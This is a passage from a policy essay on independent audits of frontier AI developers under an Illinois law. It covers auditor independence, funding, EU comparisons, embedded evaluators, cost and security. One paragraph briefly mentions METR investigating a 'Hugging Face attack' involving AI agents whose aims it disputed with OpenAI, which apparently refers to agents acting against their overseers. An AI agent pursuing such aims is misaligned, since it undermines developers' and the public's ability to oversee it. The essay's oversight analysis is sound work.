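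Occasional rechecks are less effective when there are few developers to audit. If an overseer rechecked 20% of audits at random, an auditor with ten clients would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck in a year (1 − 0.8^10), while an auditor with two clients would have only a 36% chance. But with perhaps ten developers to cover, the overseer could recheck every audit.

AI developers may also respond to audits differently from the plants in Gujarat. The plants probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator, which could have their electricity cut off, to act on more accurate reports. Illinois can seek a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation. But a leading AI developer's audit report will attract far more public attention than a factory's, which gives the developer and its auditor a stronger reason to protect their reputations.

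Illinois could adopt a central fund fairly easily, because it already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act. The legislature could add audit fees to that charge and have the emergency agency assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since an insurer loses money if an audit understates a risk. They think the evidence is too limited to recommend one funding method.

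A less drastic reform would limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least ten clients to keep each within a 10% limit, and there may not be that many developers. The limit would therefore need to be higher at first, or it would favour large accounting firms with many other clients.

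### Lessons from the EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines since 2023. As in Illinois, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Homewood and colleagues note that the four largest accounting firms carry out such audits. The EU's independence rules are stricter than Illinois's. An auditor may not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to sell it any for the next 12, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

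Two other rules that Illinois lacks would be easy to copy there. When an auditor recommends changes, the platform must report within a month on how it will make them, or explain why it won't. The platform may remove confidential information from the public version of the audit report, but it must send the full version to the regulators.

The EU law is less helpful on how to judge compliance. Its duties are set by statute, whereas an auditor in Illinois must mainly check promises that the developer wrote. But some of the EU duties are as vague as those promises. For example, platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, and an auditor has to decide what that means. The EU law also doesn't provide for random rechecks like Gujarat's, so the published audit reports can't show how often auditors are too lenient.

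### Other ways to verify a developer's claims

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs stronger arrangements for outside evaluation. The state could, for example, license private verifiers. The original 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Licensing would let the state remove a careless verifier, which Illinois can't do. But the legal protection would also give developers a strong reason to seek out the least demanding verifier, so the scheme's success would depend on how closely the state supervised the bodies it licensed.

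AB 1405 became law in September 2026. The original proposal was more modest, and would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report an auditor's misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to find and complain about, but it doesn't show that they are competent unless enrolment involves a test.

Another approach is to embed outside evaluators in the company, where they can attend meetings and see decisions as staff make them. This is particularly useful for overseeing models the company uses internally, because a yearly audit may come months after it has used and replaced a risky one. Brundage and colleagues include similar continuous access in their third level. But evaluators who work beside the same people every day may come to sympathise with them. They would be more independent if they changed companies regularly, and if the developer could not remove them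 or edit their reports.

Governments can also test models themselves. The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Governments can use classified knowledge that private auditors lack, and they don't depend on developers for income. But testing what a model can do doesn't show whether the developer followed its framework, so government testing would complement an audit without replacing it.

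METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using access that OpenAI granted voluntarily. It saw enough of the agents' messages and logs to disagree with OpenAI about the agents' aims, but it had no legal power to go beyond the limits OpenAI set. An auditor in Illinois will have a right to the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the Act provides no quick way to settle a dispute about which materials qualify. If a developer refuses a request, the auditor should record the refusal in the report and decline to confirm compliance on that point.

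### Cost, secrecy and security

A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion, though developers may still object to the expense. Staff would also have to find documents and attend interviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company can save time by reviewing its own compliance first and appointing one person to deal with the auditor. A more serious worry is that scarce experts will spend months checking paperwork instead of looking for dangerous abilities. It would be better for them to rerun evaluations and attack safeguards, and software can check much of the routine paperwork.

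Audits may also make staff more secretive. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who expect an outsider to read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Companies may fear that a written warning will count against them in a lawsuit. A framework can partly prevent this by requiring a written record of each important decision, including any dissent. A missing record would then be a breach in itself, although nobody can force people to write down their real reasons.

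The security objection is stronger, since a thief could get a developer's secrets through anyone who can see them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But an auditor can check most commitments without access to the weights. The developer can also vet the auditor's staff, record every file they open, and divide the work so that no one person sees everything.

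Illinois also lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying. Auditors who can't keep notes can't show how they reached their verdict, and nobody can recheck their work, so strict limits could make the audit useless. Auditors could instead store their notes at the developer's premises, on a computer the developer can't alter, and take away only a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The Act already requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and the contract could require it to keep the notes for the same period.
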